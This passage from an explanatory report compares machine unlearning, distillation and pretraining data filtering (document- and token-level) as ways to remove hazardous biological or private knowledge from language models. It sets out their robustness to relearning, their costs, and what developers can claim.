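$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a parameter of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random number. The damaged model then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it works again. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% of the compute. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

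These figures come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, a milder reset made hazardous knowledge slower to return, but the average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as it was pretrained on, and they expect developers with more compute to do better. Many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

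### Leaving the text out of pretraining

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of removal because the model never learns the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models with harmless proxy questions from WMDP.

Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strong version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of pretraining documents. A milder version had a small classifier review flagged documents in the last stage of training, so that fewer harmless ones were lost. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

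The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on the removed subject, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts internal states much as RMU does, quickly stopped working after training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

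O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined adversary, and think good training data would be harder to get than compute. They also tried adding documents with false information about the subject to make relearning even harder, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in pages that are otherwise fine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They either let the model see medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

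A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The advantage grew with model size. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, but no worse on other subjects.

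Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model with placeholders needed 13 times as much as a model unlearned with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The models, subjects and safeguards differed between the two studies, so the size of document filtering's advantage remains uncertain.

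The model filtered with placeholders could still learn to recognise what it should refuse. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering toxic language has had less consistent results than filtering scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can learn to be rude from almost any text, whereas precise technical facts come from a small share of documents.

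### Information from outside the model

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied passage, so it complements filtering. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

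This gap matters less where a person could find and understand the same page without the model. It can even be useful, because a company that keeps its model's parameters private could give only vetted biologists access to a database on the filtered subject.

When Yu and colleagues put personal records in a Llama agent's prompt or in a database it could search, the agent leaked them on 22–86% of queries, while tests of the model's parameters found nothing. One method that edits the model's reasoning reduced leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46% of queries. But the search tool's output still contained the data, and the overall leak rate stayed at 86%. A company that receives a deletion request therefore has to delete the database entry as well as remove the data from the model.

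### What a developer can claim

| Method | Depth of removal | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or difference | Unclear, since the model often breaks | Low | Severe loss of fluency and general ability |
| NPO or RMU | Shallow for pretrained knowledge | Low | Loss of related knowledge |
| Unlearning, then a fresh student | Close to an oracle in some tests on small models | About that of pretraining | Depend on the unlearned teacher |
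| Unlearning, then a partial reset | Adjustable | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Some loss of general ability if the repair is short |
| Filtering documents | Deep, but misses short passages | A new pretraining run, plus under 1% for the filter | Loss of some harmless text |
| Filtering tokens | Deepest in direct comparison | A new pretraining run, plus a token classifier | Slight loss in neighbouring subjects |

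A developer who uses NPO or RMU can claim that the model is less likely to state the information in ordinary use. That may be enough for a product whose parameters stay private, but it isn't the same as deleting the information. A good score on a forgetting test after gradient ascent means little until the developer has shown that the model still works.

After distillation, the developer can claim that the model relearned the subject about as slowly as one that never saw it, if a test has shown this. The claim should state how much retraining the test used, because longer retraining might succeed. After filtering, the developer can say what the filter removed and how often it misses relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, by 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

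A developer can support the claim that a person's records had no part in a model's training only by finding every copy and retraining the model without them. If the person requests deletion after pretraining, it is too late to filter the records out of the current model's training data. The developer can delete the stored copies, block the current model from revealing the information and leave it out of the next pretraining run, but the current model may still contain it.
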